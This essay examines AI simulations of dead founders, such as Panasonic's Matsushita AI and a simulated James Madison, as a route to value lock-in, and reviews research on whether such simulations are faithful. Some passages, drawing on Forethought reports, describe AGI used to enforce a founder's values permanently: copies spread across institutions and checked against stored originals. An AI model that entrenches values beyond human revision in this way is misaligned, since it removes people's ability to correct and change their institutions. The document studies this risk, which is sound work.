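# AI simulations of founders and past authorities as a route to value lock-in

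## What simulated founders are and how they might lock in values

A simulated authority is an AI system that answers questions as a particular dead founder, leader or teacher supposedly would. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) traces the early chatbots of the dead to the mid-2010s, when Eugenia Kuyda built one from the text messages of a friend who had died, and the journalist James Vlahos built another to preserve the stories of his dying father. Companies and churches have since begun to use them too. An institution that can ask a simulation of its founder about a new dilemma has less need to work out its own view, so its old values may persist where they would otherwise have changed.

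The best-known corporate example comes from Panasonic, the Japanese electronics group. In November 2024 it announced an AI version of Konosuke Matsushita, who founded the company in 1918, died in 1989 and is still known in Japan as the "god of management". According to Bloomberg (2024), Panasonic and the Matsuo Institute, a body affiliated with the University of Tokyo, built it from his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. Panasonic said that fewer and fewer people had trained under Matsushita himself, and that it wanted another way to pass his vision on to the next generation. In a demonstration described in Fortune's *Japan's 'god of management' has come back as an AI avatar* (2024), the AI was asked whether a good life means a long one, and it replied that the secret is to keep the spirit of youth. That reply binds nobody, but Panasonic also hoped to develop the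 system until it could help with business decisions, and an answer about whether to close a factory, for example, might be binding.

Onishi, Takagishi and colleagues (2025), who developed the Matsushita simulation, describe how it works in *「松下幸之助」再現AIシステムの開発*. They started from a collection of Matsushita's remarks, put the old-fashioned wording into standard modern Japanese, removed duplicates and paired each remark with a question it could plausibly answer. When a user speaks, the system transcribes the question, looks up ten stored remarks that seem relevant and passes them to a language model, which composes a reply in Matsushita's manner. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Two further models turn the reply into his voice and a video of him speaking. The language model therefore writes the sentences itself, drawing on Matsushita's remarks only so far as the lookup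 finds relevant ones.

Eight raters, Matsushita scholars and people who had learned from him, scored the system in three rounds, and the developers kept revising it in response to the scores and comments. On a five-point scale, the improved version scored higher for resembling his way of talking (4.45, up from 3.06) than for factual accuracy (3.90, up from 2.70). Their revisions included rewriting the model's instructions to add historical background, such as the Depression and the post-war recovery, and to give priority to remarks connected with ideas like "management philosophy" and "respect for people". When asked what matters most in management, the system answered passion before this change and respect for people after it. Matsushita, who had been dead for more than thirty years, may well have believed both, but the new instructions are the most likely cause of the new answer.

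Panasonic has since described the system more cautiously. In a footnote to its *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026), it says the AI is "not intended to replicate or represent Konosuke Matsushita himself" and serves to convey his philosophy and way of thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' paper, whose stated aim was to reproduce his thought and speech faithfully. A manager who hears the founder's voice giving the founder's opinions also may not have the footnote in mind.

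The habit of asking what Matsushita would do predates the AI. Kato (2005), in *今日的視点から幸之助思想を訴求する歴史館特別展*, describes exhibitions the company's museum has held around the anniversary of his death. From 2001 the museum chose themes from the firm's current management problems and invited employees to study how Matsushita would have thought and acted. Employees and curators had to work out the answer themselves and could disagree about it, whereas the AI supplies one for them.

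Matsushita comes close to being a canonised authority, meaning a person or text whose word an institution treats as settling disputes after the author's death. Panasonic states in its Basic Business Philosophy that the group has always striven to adhere to the management philosophy he established. That is much weaker than treating someone's word as final, as many believers treat scripture and most courts treat a constitution. A machine that could speak for the author could change the most in those stronger cases.

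### Four kinds of simulation

Systems called digital clones or AI avatars vary widely in what they can do. For lock-in, the most important ability is handling open questions, meaning those that the authority's recorded words do not settle.

A scripted avatar lacks that ability. It delivers words that somebody chose beforehand, so it cannot respond to a dilemma that its makers did not foresee. Spitale and Germani mention StoryFile, a Californian company whose customers "interact" with pre-recorded video interviews, and the Chinese firm SenseTime, which used recordings of its founder Tang Xiao'ou to have a digital clone of him deliver a speech months after his death. Such performances can still be influential. In 2025 the family of Chris Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident, made an AI video in which his likeness addressed his killer at the sentencing with words of forgiveness, and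 the Arizona judge remarked that he "loved that AI".

The second kind is a general language model with a persona, a body of writings, or both. The Matsushita AI is one. Fortune mentions two parallels that also appear to be of this kind: the AI Buddha that Japanese researchers launched in 2022 with about 1,000 teachings from Buddhist texts, and the AI Jesus that a Swiss church installed in 2024. These systems will answer nearly anything, which is both their attraction and their problem. A simple lookup normally returns the ten remarks nearest to the question even when none is close, and the model then replies just as fluently as when some are. The model has also learned from texts written after the time of the person it simulates. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a present-day model to behave as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it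 learned from later texts.

Some researchers get round this by training a model only on texts from a given period. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on nothing published after 1930. Its training text runs to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English (Willison, 2026, in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training text stops a year before the First World War and contains only 54 billion tokens. Such models have no knowledge of what came later, but they don't represent a particular person. The *TimeCapsule* project (2026), which built a model of the years 1800 to 1875, describes a possible interface that connects us "not to a person, but to a period". The main benchmark for the task, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), has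 the same limit. It tests whether models can write like an American fashion writer of the 1870s, for example, rather than a named individual, and finds none fully persuasive yet.

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technique for copying the structure of a living or preserved brain into software so exactly that the copy thinks as the original did. People could then question the founder, or something with a strong claim to be the founder. It would not work for anyone whose brain has already decayed, which includes every founder of a world religion.

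Much of the worry concerns an intermediate possibility. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), consider what institutions could do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such a system could question an institution's leaders at length while they are alive about how they want their principles applied in many edge cases, and store enough about them to predict later what they would have thought. This is the same design as the Matsushita AI, but with a far better model and a founder who cooperates.

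### Entrenchment and lock-in

A value is entrenched when it becomes harder or slower to change, though change remains possible. A supermajority rule entrenches a constitution, and a simulated founder who always repeats the founding doctrine might similarly entrench that doctrine by making every reformer argue against the simulation. Value lock-in is much stronger. It occurs when the range of values that powerful actors might come to hold narrows sharply and stays narrow for a very long time.

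That wording follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who define lock-in by probabilities. There is real uncertainty before the event about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial chance. In the case they worry about most, global value lock-in, all powerful actors end up with values from a reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They require this to last at least millions of years.

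Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had used the term differently. In *The precipice* (2020), he describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and on the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take from his book, lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's test depends on what people are able to do, while their own depends on what is likely to happen. The two tests can give very different results for simulated founders. Suppose a board has the legal power to switch off its simulated founder at any time, but its culture is such that no director ever would. Nothing is locked in by Ord's test, because the board can still switch the founder off, but the founder's values may be locked in by the probabilistic test. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025)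 that cases like this, where the people in charge could change course but won't, are among the central ones that the word should cover. His reading seems right for simulated founders, since their influence depends on deference.

The probabilistic definition has drawbacks, which its inventors admit. It does not distinguish a society that rashly committed to its first guess from one that reflected for centuries, settled on a view and would still listen to a good argument. It also leaves open whether the result is bad, and they think some things, such as basic human rights, might be worth making very stable. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp threshold for how far uncertainty must fall to count as lock-in. Entrenchment and lock-in therefore differ in degree, though the difference is very large. A corporate creed that survived for a century would be remarkable, but it would still fall short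 of the millions of years by a factor of at least ten thousand.

*What is lock-in*, a survey from the group Formation Research, summarises Ord as dividing dystopias into three kinds: those that nobody wants but nobody can escape, those that a few people enforce on the rest, and those that people want because they are misguided. A community that is misguided in loving its simulated founder would be the third kind, and would have few dissidents to point out the mistake.

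### The argument in four premises

The claim that simulated founders could lock in values rests on four premises.

1. A simulation can answer open questions as the authority would have.
2. People with power treat its answers as binding.
3. Doctrines have changed largely because dead authorities could not answer.
4. The simulation, and the institution obeying it, can be kept unchanged for a long time.

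The first is a claim about fidelity, meaning how close a simulation's answers are to what the person would have said. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the people who wrote the Bible influenced today's world more than people who lived before writing, but that nobody can work out what those writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas new technologies bring, because they recorded too few of their views. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, a more capable model would not solve the problem, because it could not supply the missing evidence. Fidelity should be hardest to reach for the ancient teachers whose word carries the most weight, and easiest for recent or future leaders who leave millions of words behind and perhaps give interviews for this purpose. Matsushita is somewhere in the middle.

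Deference, in the second premise, means treating an answer as binding because of who gives it, regardless of the reasons behind it. It matters just as much that the premise is about people with power. Five directors who feel unable to overrule a simulated founder could keep a company from changing, while ten thousand employees might chat with it and have no effect on what the company does. Spitale and Germani describe the private form of the risk, in which a user starts to treat a chatbot's replies as having the dead person's authority and makes life decisions because "my AI mom said so".

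The third premise draws on history. MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values: people die, they cannot fully determine what the next generation will believe, and they cannot set up institutions that will reliably represent their aims afterwards. A canonised text only partly overcomes the first obstacle, because each generation must still decide how the text applies to cases the author never saw, and may drift from the author's views or improve on them. If the author could reply, later generations would have less room to do either.

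How much change would shrink depends on how much of it has come through successors in the past. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have unsettled governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion. A simulated founder would directly affect only the second, by changing what happens at succession. Isolated Japan, for example, had almost entirely suppressed guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to re-arm. A simulated founder's advice, however faithful, would not have kept the fleet away. The third premise is probably more plausible for religions and courts, which change largely by interpretation, than for states and companies, which also have to respond to armies or competitors.

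The first three premises are that a faithful simulation exists, that the powerful obey it, and that doctrine used to change mainly because the dead could no longer speak. Together they establish only entrenchment, meaning a slower pace of change. The next leadership can still retire the simulation, a rival faction can commission another from the same writings, or the software can fall out of use. The simulation can also change, as the Matsushita AI did when it gave a different account of what matters most in management after its developers revised it. Lock-in, where a narrow range of values stays narrow, therefore requires the fourth premise, permanence, in two respects: the simulation must stay the same, and people must keep consulting it.

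MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent by aligning an AGI with it, giving the AGI the means to enforce it, storing copies in several places and periodically reloading the original to check that the working versions have not shifted. He compares this to conjuring up "the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" and asking them, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. In another of his examples, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s, or trains a close imitation of it, and copies then fill the Politburo, the police and the army. In both examples the AI can enforce the founder's values as well as advise on them, so obedience no longer depends on human reverence. On the largely technical question of whether AI could keep an institution stable in this way, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it would be feasible given AGI. They say much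 less about how likely anyone is to do it.

Even all four premises together would give lock-in only within one institution. Global lock-in requires that institution to dominate the others, or the others to lock in their values too. Entrenchment can also develop into lock-in gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that an institution can secure itself for a few decades, then use those decades to arrange for a few centuries of stability, with no sharp moment when lock-in occurs. A simulated founder who advises each generation to keep the simulation running, and to devote a little more to protecting it, would fit that pattern.

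People may also believe in a simulation that is unfaithful. Deference depends on belief, so the institution still obeys, but it entrenches something other than the founder's values. Some of what it entrenches will come from the controller, meaning whoever chooses the simulation's data, instructions and updates. The Matsushita AI's shift from passion to respect for people is a small example. The rest will come from the underlying model, which fills gaps with whatever its training made likely. Neither influence requires bad faith. A controller who sincerely wants the founder's true opinion must still decide which remarks count as central, and a dead founder cannot object to that choice.

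### An invented example

A small calculation shows how fidelity and deference interact. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose a community follows the writings of a dead founder, and each generation faces ten new questions. The writings settle four, and interpreters decide three of the other six against the founder's likely view. Over eight generations, or roughly two centuries, that adds up to 24 departures. Each may be an improvement or a mistake.

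Now the community acquires a simulation that can answer five of the six open questions, and it follows the simulation's answers 90% of the time. It follows 4.5 answers per generation and decides the other 1.5 questions as it always has, half of them against the founder. If every answer is faithful, departures fall to 0.75 per generation, or 6 in all. If the community follows the answers only 50% of the time, it decides 3.5 questions per generation and departures total 14.

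Next, let 30% of the followed answers be unfaithful. In the 90% case this adds 1.35 departures per generation, and the total climbs from 6 to about 17. In general, if *f* is the share of answers that the community follows and *u* the share of those that are unfaithful, departures per generation come to

3 − 5*f*(0.5 − *u*).

The simulation keeps the community closer to the founder only while *u* is below one half, the rate at which the human interpreters departed from him.

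| Over eight generations | Open questions the community decides itself | Departures it chose | Departures through the simulation's errors | All departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 48 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Faithful, followed 90% of the time | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Faithful, followed 50% of the time | 28 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 30% unfaithful, followed 90% of the time | 12 | 6 | about 11 | about 17 |
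| 50% unfaithful, followed 90% of the time | 12 | 6 | 18 | 24 |

A historian who counted departures in the bottom row's community would find 24, as many as in the community that never had a simulation, and might conclude that the tradition was as lively as ever. But members chose only six of those departures themselves, and the other 18 came from a simulation that they took for their founder. Fidelity affects the last two columns of the table but not the first two. In this model, how much the community decides for itself depends only on how many questions the simulation answers and how often people obey.

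The model is crude. It treats questions as separate, although in practice one ruling shapes the next, and it treats the simulation's errors as random, although a controller's errors would tend to lean one way. It also assumes that the simulation runs for two hundred years and that nobody loses patience with it. If the community instead abandons a faithful simulation, followed 90% of the time, after four generations, it makes 3 departures before then and 12 in the next four generations, for a total of 15, and it can reopen every question that the simulation had closed.

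## Whether a model can say what a dead person would have said

How often a real simulation would answer unfaithfully depends first on how its makers build it. They use four main methods, often in combination, and each can introduce modern assumptions.

The easiest method is to instruct a general language model to answer as a given person, or as someone of a given time, but knowledge from after that time can leak into the replies. *TimeCapsule* mentions that GPT-5.1 defines an airplane as "a vehicle soaring above the clouds", an answer that would give away any simulation of 1875. Its developers, Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian, also describe a subtler failure, in which the model copies old diction but keeps modern politics and ethics. They argue that this happens but do not measure it. This error would be worse in a simulated founder, because anyone would notice the airplane, while followers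 might welcome a surprisingly enlightened opinion.

The Matsushita AI uses retrieval, which keeps replies close to Matsushita's genuine remarks only when some of them are on topic. If a manager asks about remote work and the nearest stored remark is about loyalty, the present-day model supplies the reasoning that connects the two.

Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on 340 examples drawn from 160 old books, and compared the result with the original model on their benchmark, Chronologic. Using a classifier they had trained to tell genuine period prose from machine imitations, they scored the authenticity of the model's writing at 11.9 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 88.4 after. The model's score for composing passages that suited their context rose much less, from 44.0 to 53.8, and its score for filling gaps in period texts fell from 65.6 to 38.9. So a model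 fine-tuned to imitate a founder could sound far more convincing than the original model while understanding the founder's arguments less well.

The fourth method, training a model on period texts alone, keeps later knowledge out but leaves the model unable to answer questions about later developments sensibly. *TimeCapsule*, which was trained on 16 billion words, described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". The printed record is also not a fair sample of what people thought. More than a third of its documents are parliamentary or legal, and masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. Modern assumptions can return when developers train such a model to converse, and Underwood and colleagues expect historical models to "lose some of their purity" as they become able to talk to us.

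### What Chronologic measures

Chronologic, which Underwood and colleagues released in September 2026, has 866 questions about English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. The answers come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question specifies a context. One is about how central Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer must suit a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and physician who gave much of the credit to Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers is also an authentic opinion, taken from an 1882 British government report that credits Macaulay.

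The researchers score models in two ways. With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities anyone can inspect, they check whether the model gives the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. They also let models write freely and have another AI model judge the results. On 520 simpler questions the judge sees the new answer next to a genuine one, without labels, and passes it if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions allow partial credit. For these the judge compares the new answer with several reference answers, some genuine and some flawed, and the researchers turn the wins and losses into a strength, *θ*, much as chess federations rate players. In this system, known as a Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

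1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*A − *θ*B)).

A last step converts strengths into scores, on a scale where genuine answers average 90 out of 100.

One of these questions asks whether an American army engineer in 1861 would have expected rifled guns to replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o replied that the two would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The answer beat the two weakest references, lost to two better imitations and scored about 16 points. The researchers suspect that the quoted phrase lowered the score, since an engineer in 1861 could not have been so sure which gun would win.

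Period training helps a great deal on the first kind of scoring. On questions that call for a composed passage, the period-trained Talkie 1930 gave the genuine answer the highest probability 24.9% of the time. A sister model of the same size, trained on web text, managed 13.6%. When the models have to write the answers themselves, the commercial ones are far ahead:

| Model | Filling gaps | Composing passages | Knowledge and inference |
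|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie seems to have absorbed what period writers tended to say, but it can't follow complicated instructions. The commercial models can follow them but seem to have absorbed less from period writing. Composing passages is the task closest to what a simulated founder does, and the best models still score about 18 points below genuine text on it, with no gain from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra. The models' passages tend toward caricature. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women are exaggeratedly pious.

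The same models are better at recognizing imitations than at writing them. When the researchers paired a model's own poor answers with genuine ones, the reasoning models picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time. This is probably because a single mistake is enough to expose an imitation. For example, Claude Opus 5 recognized an imitation of a sentence about sleeves from an 1870s ladies' magazine because a real fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve. Developers could use this skill to filter a simulation's drafts. But in the main experiment the models always had a genuine answer to compare with, and no such answer exists for an open question.

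Human review may not be a reliable check on these models. Pairs of readers who judged the same answers for Chronologic agreed two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. Two humanities scholars who tested *TimeCapsule* mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output.

Chronologic shows that models respond to social position. GPT-5.4 lost nearly 14 points on composing passages when the researchers gave it the wrong contexts. Predicting what a named individual would have said is harder. Even when a question names an author, the scoring is meant to accept any answer that someone in that position might plausibly have given. Two factory owners in the same city and decade could have held opposite views on laying off workers, and a model could score well with either view. Yet institutions revere founders largely for how they differed from their peers.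 The researchers also avoided well-known, widely quoted authors so that models could not simply recite them, and that rule would exclude nearly everyone whose words an institution treats as binding.

### Simulating people who could still be asked

To test a simulation of a particular person, researchers need that person's own answers to new questions. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model without cherry-picking, and had people guess which of the five answers was his. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, though the researchers had predicted 80%, and readers of philosophy blogs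 were right 48% of the time.

GPT-3 is very weak by the standards of 2026. A current model would probably fool the experts more often, but that would not prove that it says what Dennett would have said. Experts choose the answer that best fits what they already believe about him, so an answer that repeats his familiar themes has an advantage over one in which he says something new. On a question about robots, the experts preferred one of the model's answers to Dennett's own, and Dennett later qualified what he had said. His considered view was therefore not the experts' favourite, and not quite his first reply either. The researchers could find that out only because he was alive. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Strasser gives this as a reason for choosing him over Kant. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now run the same check on a better model.

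Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested many more people in less depth. An AI interviewer spoke to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on subjects ranging from their life story to their experiences of arrest. A language model then read a person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and predicted that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants answered the questions themselves and did so again two weeks later. The experiment became known for an accuracy of 85%, a figure that *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains as the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. A revised version from November 2026, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives the separate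 figures:

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

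The 85% is less impressive than it sounds because, as the second row shows, giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% on the same measure (59.3 divided by 79.5) and requires no knowledge of any individual. A fairer test is how far the simulation gets from that baseline toward people's own consistency. The interview gets it halfway, and adding survey answers gets it two-thirds of the way. The models do learn something substantial about individuals, mostly about the attitudes they express. When participants played economic games for real money, the richest simulations predicted their choices no better than the average choice did. Deciding whether to close a factory is arguably more like those games than like a survey.

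Later experiments are less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared people with their "twins" on 164 outcomes in 19 preregistered studies, on topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between person and twin averaged 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the twins were only modestly more accurate than the underlying model without any personal information. Older models and noisier outcomes may explain part of why these results are weaker than the survey results. Another likely cause is that the models had to predict outcomes less similar to the information they were given. Park and colleagues themselves suggest that survey answers predict other survey answers well because the two are the same kind of data.

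*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) looked at personality questionnaires and reached a similar conclusion. A model can have a low average error by predicting that everyone is fairly ordinary. Many of the models it tested predicted roughly what they would have predicted for anyone, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. This is a concern for simulations of founders, because founders are seldom ordinary people.

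### Why accuracy on old questions doesn't settle new ones

Researchers can test a simulation of a dead person by hiding some of the person's remarks, asking the model the questions those remarks answered, and comparing its answers with the remarks. This is worth doing, but if the person is famous, the model may have been trained on the hidden remarks. Underwood and colleagues checked for this by asking four models to supply obscure names missing from passages of 16 books. The models gave no correct answers in 240 attempts, but the team had deliberately chosen obscure books. A model has very likely been trained on most of what a celebrated founder published.

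The second weakness is that recorded remarks cover an unrepresentative sample of questions, which would be a problem even if the model had never seen the hidden remarks. The remarks concern subjects that arose in the founder's lifetime and that the founder was willing to discuss. Other questions remain open because the subject didn't exist yet, or because the founder avoided it or gave contradictory hints about it. A simulation could predict 90% of the hidden remarks and do little better than chance on the open questions, and the test results wouldn't show the difference.

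Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four more. For the remaining half, the model has to rely largely on what similar people usually think. This works tolerably for survey questions, where the usual answer is right more than half the time. If a religious community asks a simulation of its founder about embryo editing, the model has no usual answer to fall back on, so it would probably supply the opinion that present-day writers expect from such a founder.

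A better test would split a person's record by date. Developers could give a model everything that Matsushita said before the oil crisis of 1973, ask it about the problems that followed, and compare its answers with what he went on to say. They would need a base model that had not been trained on the later remarks, which is a good use for period training. But the test would cover a gap of only a few years, while an institution might consult a simulation of its founder for centuries. There may also be no fact about what a founder would have said so long after his death. The people in Park and colleagues' experiment changed about a fifth of their answers within two weeks, and a founder who had lived another fifty years would have changed many more. Developers would have to choose separately between a frozen version of the founder and an informed one that allows for such changes.

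The first premise of the lock-in argument is that a simulation can answer open questions as the authority would have. Support for this premise is therefore mixed. It looks reasonable when the founder is recent and well recorded and the question is close to ones the founder discussed. For more distant questions it is a conjecture, and the weak correlations in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* count against it. Better models could answer such questions more accurately, but it would be hard to confirm that they did.

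### Thousands of recordings or a few disputed letters

The evidence suggests that the fidelity of a simulated founder depends less on how much material the founder left behind than on the range of subjects it covers. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interview covered so many subjects that even a fifth of it touched on several. Three thousand recordings of a businessman talking about management might add little after the first few hundred, and would reveal less about his views on, say, privacy than one candid conversation about it.

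The apostle Paul is an example of a founder at the other extreme. Thirteen New Testament letters bear his name, and most scholars are confident that he wrote seven of them. Those seven total roughly 24,000 Greek words, nearly four times the length of an average transcript in Park and colleagues' experiment, but very little else survives from Paul's surroundings. Claude Opus 5.5 can infer a great deal from a short interview with a living American because it has read an enormous amount by and about other living Americans. Most of what a model has read about Paul is commentary from the nearly two thousand years since, so a simulated Paul might well give Augustine's or Luther's opinion in Paul's voice. Far too few first-century texts survive to avoid this by training a model on them alone.

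Anyone simulating Paul would also have to decide which letters to include. The clearest prohibition on women teaching is in the First Letter to Timothy, which many scholars think somebody else wrote in his name after his death. A simulation that drew on all thirteen letters would probably give stricter answers on the subject than one that drew on only seven. *Speaking for the Dead* (2026) compares public AI simulations of the dead with ancient writings of this kind, and argues that in both cases a community produces new speech from the traces a dead person left and treats it as significant. The comparison is apt, and it also shows how long a mistaken attribution can last, since Christians read First Timothy as Paul's own for most of their history. For Matsushita, by contrast, recordings exist, so a sceptic can at least check whether he said the words the system is supposed to draw on.

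### How invented answers change what people remember

An unfaithful answer can do harm after the conversation ends. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward uses the term "mnemonic distortion" when a simulation's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of how people remember that person. Ward traces the problem to the way language models use the same voice and style whether they are repeating what the person said, extrapolating from it, or inventing something. Ward compares this to a biography that mixes true and invented passages without marking which is which. A reader who recognises the true passages will tend to trust the rest.

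SmarterArticles describes a case from Fudan University researchers' interviews with 26 people who had talked to simulations of their dead. A woman showed a photograph to a simulation of her grandmother, and it replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the system had made it up, and only her grandmother could have told her.

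Experimental evidence on chatbots and memory supports this. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them questions about it, five of which were misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a written survey, and the false memories were still there a week later. The researchers misled participants on purpose, so the study is closer to deliberate manipulation than to a simulation's unintended errors. But the participants had seen the events themselves, whereas most members of an old institution never met its founder and have no memories to check the simulation against.

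The people at Panasonic best placed to object when a simulated Matsushita misrepresents him are those who trained under him, and their number is shrinking. Once they are gone, a manager might quote one of the simulation's invented answers in a speech, a colleague might mistake it for Matsushita's own words, and it might eventually enter the collection of remarks that the next version draws on. Developers who later tested that version against the collection would then count agreement with the invented remark as evidence of accuracy.

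Ward thinks the risk depends on design. One design has the system talk about the dead person in the third person instead of speaking as them. Pinter and Brubaker (2026) tried both forms with 16 people and found that participants often ignored the difference, chatting with the third-person version as if the dead were present. Participants also cared more about whether a reply felt right emotionally than whether it was accurate. A stricter design allows only recorded answers. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, a subscription service for which people narrate their life stories so that relatives can later "converse" with an avatar that only retrieves those stories. A simulation of a founder built this way would not lead people to remember invented opinions as the founder's, but it could not answer an open question, which is true of any scripted avatar.

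## Whether to simulate founders as they were or as they might have become

A manager who asks what Matsushita would say about remote work might want an answer from any of three versions of him. A frozen version would keep the beliefs and values he held at a chosen date, such as 1980, and answer as he might have if someone had described remote work to him then. An informed version would keep his values but learn what has happened since, including how remote workers have performed, and could revise its judgments. An idealised version would also hear the best arguments on every side and have time to reflect on them, so its values might change too.

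All three could be presented as the founder's opinion, but they would entrench different things. A company that obeyed the frozen version would be stuck with Matsushita's particular judgments, while one that obeyed the informed version would be stuck only with the values behind them. An idealised version might lead the company to almost any position that good arguments support.

### James Madison on slavery and citizenship

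The choice matters most when a founder's practice contradicted the founder's principles. James Madison, the fourth American president and one of the main drafters of the Constitution, held people in slavery all his life. But in 1783 he wrote that he could not punish an enslaved man named Billey merely for wanting the liberty that Americans had so often proclaimed the right "of every human being". Someone might ask a simulated Madison whether freed people and their descendants should be full citizens.

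A simulation of Madison as he was at the end of his life would probably say no. He favoured gradual emancipation, but in 1819 he argued that freed people should settle permanently away from white Americans, because he thought white prejudice probably could not be changed. In 1833 he became president of the American Colonization Society, which sent free Black Americans to Liberia.

An informed version of Madison would know that the colonisation scheme moved fewer than 20,000 people, that the United States abolished slavery and made the freed people citizens, and that white opinion eventually changed a great deal. If Madison opposed equal citizenship only because he expected prejudice to last for ever, he should now support it. But perhaps he shared the prejudice, or found resettlement a convenient reason to put off emancipation. We can't tell from his letters, because all of these motives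 led to the same conclusion in his lifetime. His response would also depend on which facts he was given. A briefing on the Civil War, lynching and a century of segregation would be just as accurate, and might convince him that he had been right about prejudice.

An idealised simulation of Madison would have to face the contradiction between slavery and a right that belongs to every human being. Reflection could lead it to support full equality for Black Americans, and for women, whom the real Madison never proposed to let vote. But it could also resolve the contradiction by rejecting the principle, as John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator of the next generation, did in 1848 when he told the Senate that there was no truth in the claim that all men are born free and equal. Most people today would expect a reflective Madison to keep the principle and give up slavery, but that expectation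 may owe more to their values than to his, since the real Madison had fifty years to do so and did not.

Bergman (2026), in *The Foundry*, describes a simulated Madison that shows how easily the versions blur. The simulation is designed to be frozen. In *The Madison Constitution*, the 5,000-word character description that guides it, Madison says he knows nothing of events after his death in 1836 and does not apologise "in the manner of the twenty-first century". Yet he also says that he "died still owning" the people he held in slavery, which he could hardly have reported in 1836, and calls this the greatest moral failure of his life and generation. The passage on slavery omits his support for resettlement. Bergman drew on 468,000 words by Madison but also on 1.8 million words of biography, most of it modern, and the result is a somewhat idealised Madison, though nothing indicates that Bergman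 intended this.

Bergman's tests were unlikely to expose the problem, because an AI model scored the answers against the same character description. Even so, one version that averaged 8.8 out of 10 scored lowest on two questions about slavery, and an earlier version had invented history in answering both.

### What originalists have worked out

American lawyers have argued over a similar choice for decades. Originalists hold that the Constitution still means what it meant when it was adopted and that judges should follow that meaning, but they disagree about where to find it.

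Original intent, the form of the theory closest to a simulated founder, is based on what the framers wanted to achieve. One difficulty is that there were many framers. Rakove (2026), in *James Madison*, points out that several framers and important committees spent months on the Constitution, and that the Convention rejected several of the proposals Madison worked hardest for. One would have let the national government veto any state law. A perfectly faithful simulation of Madison might therefore explain the Constitution he would have preferred rather than the one the states ratified.

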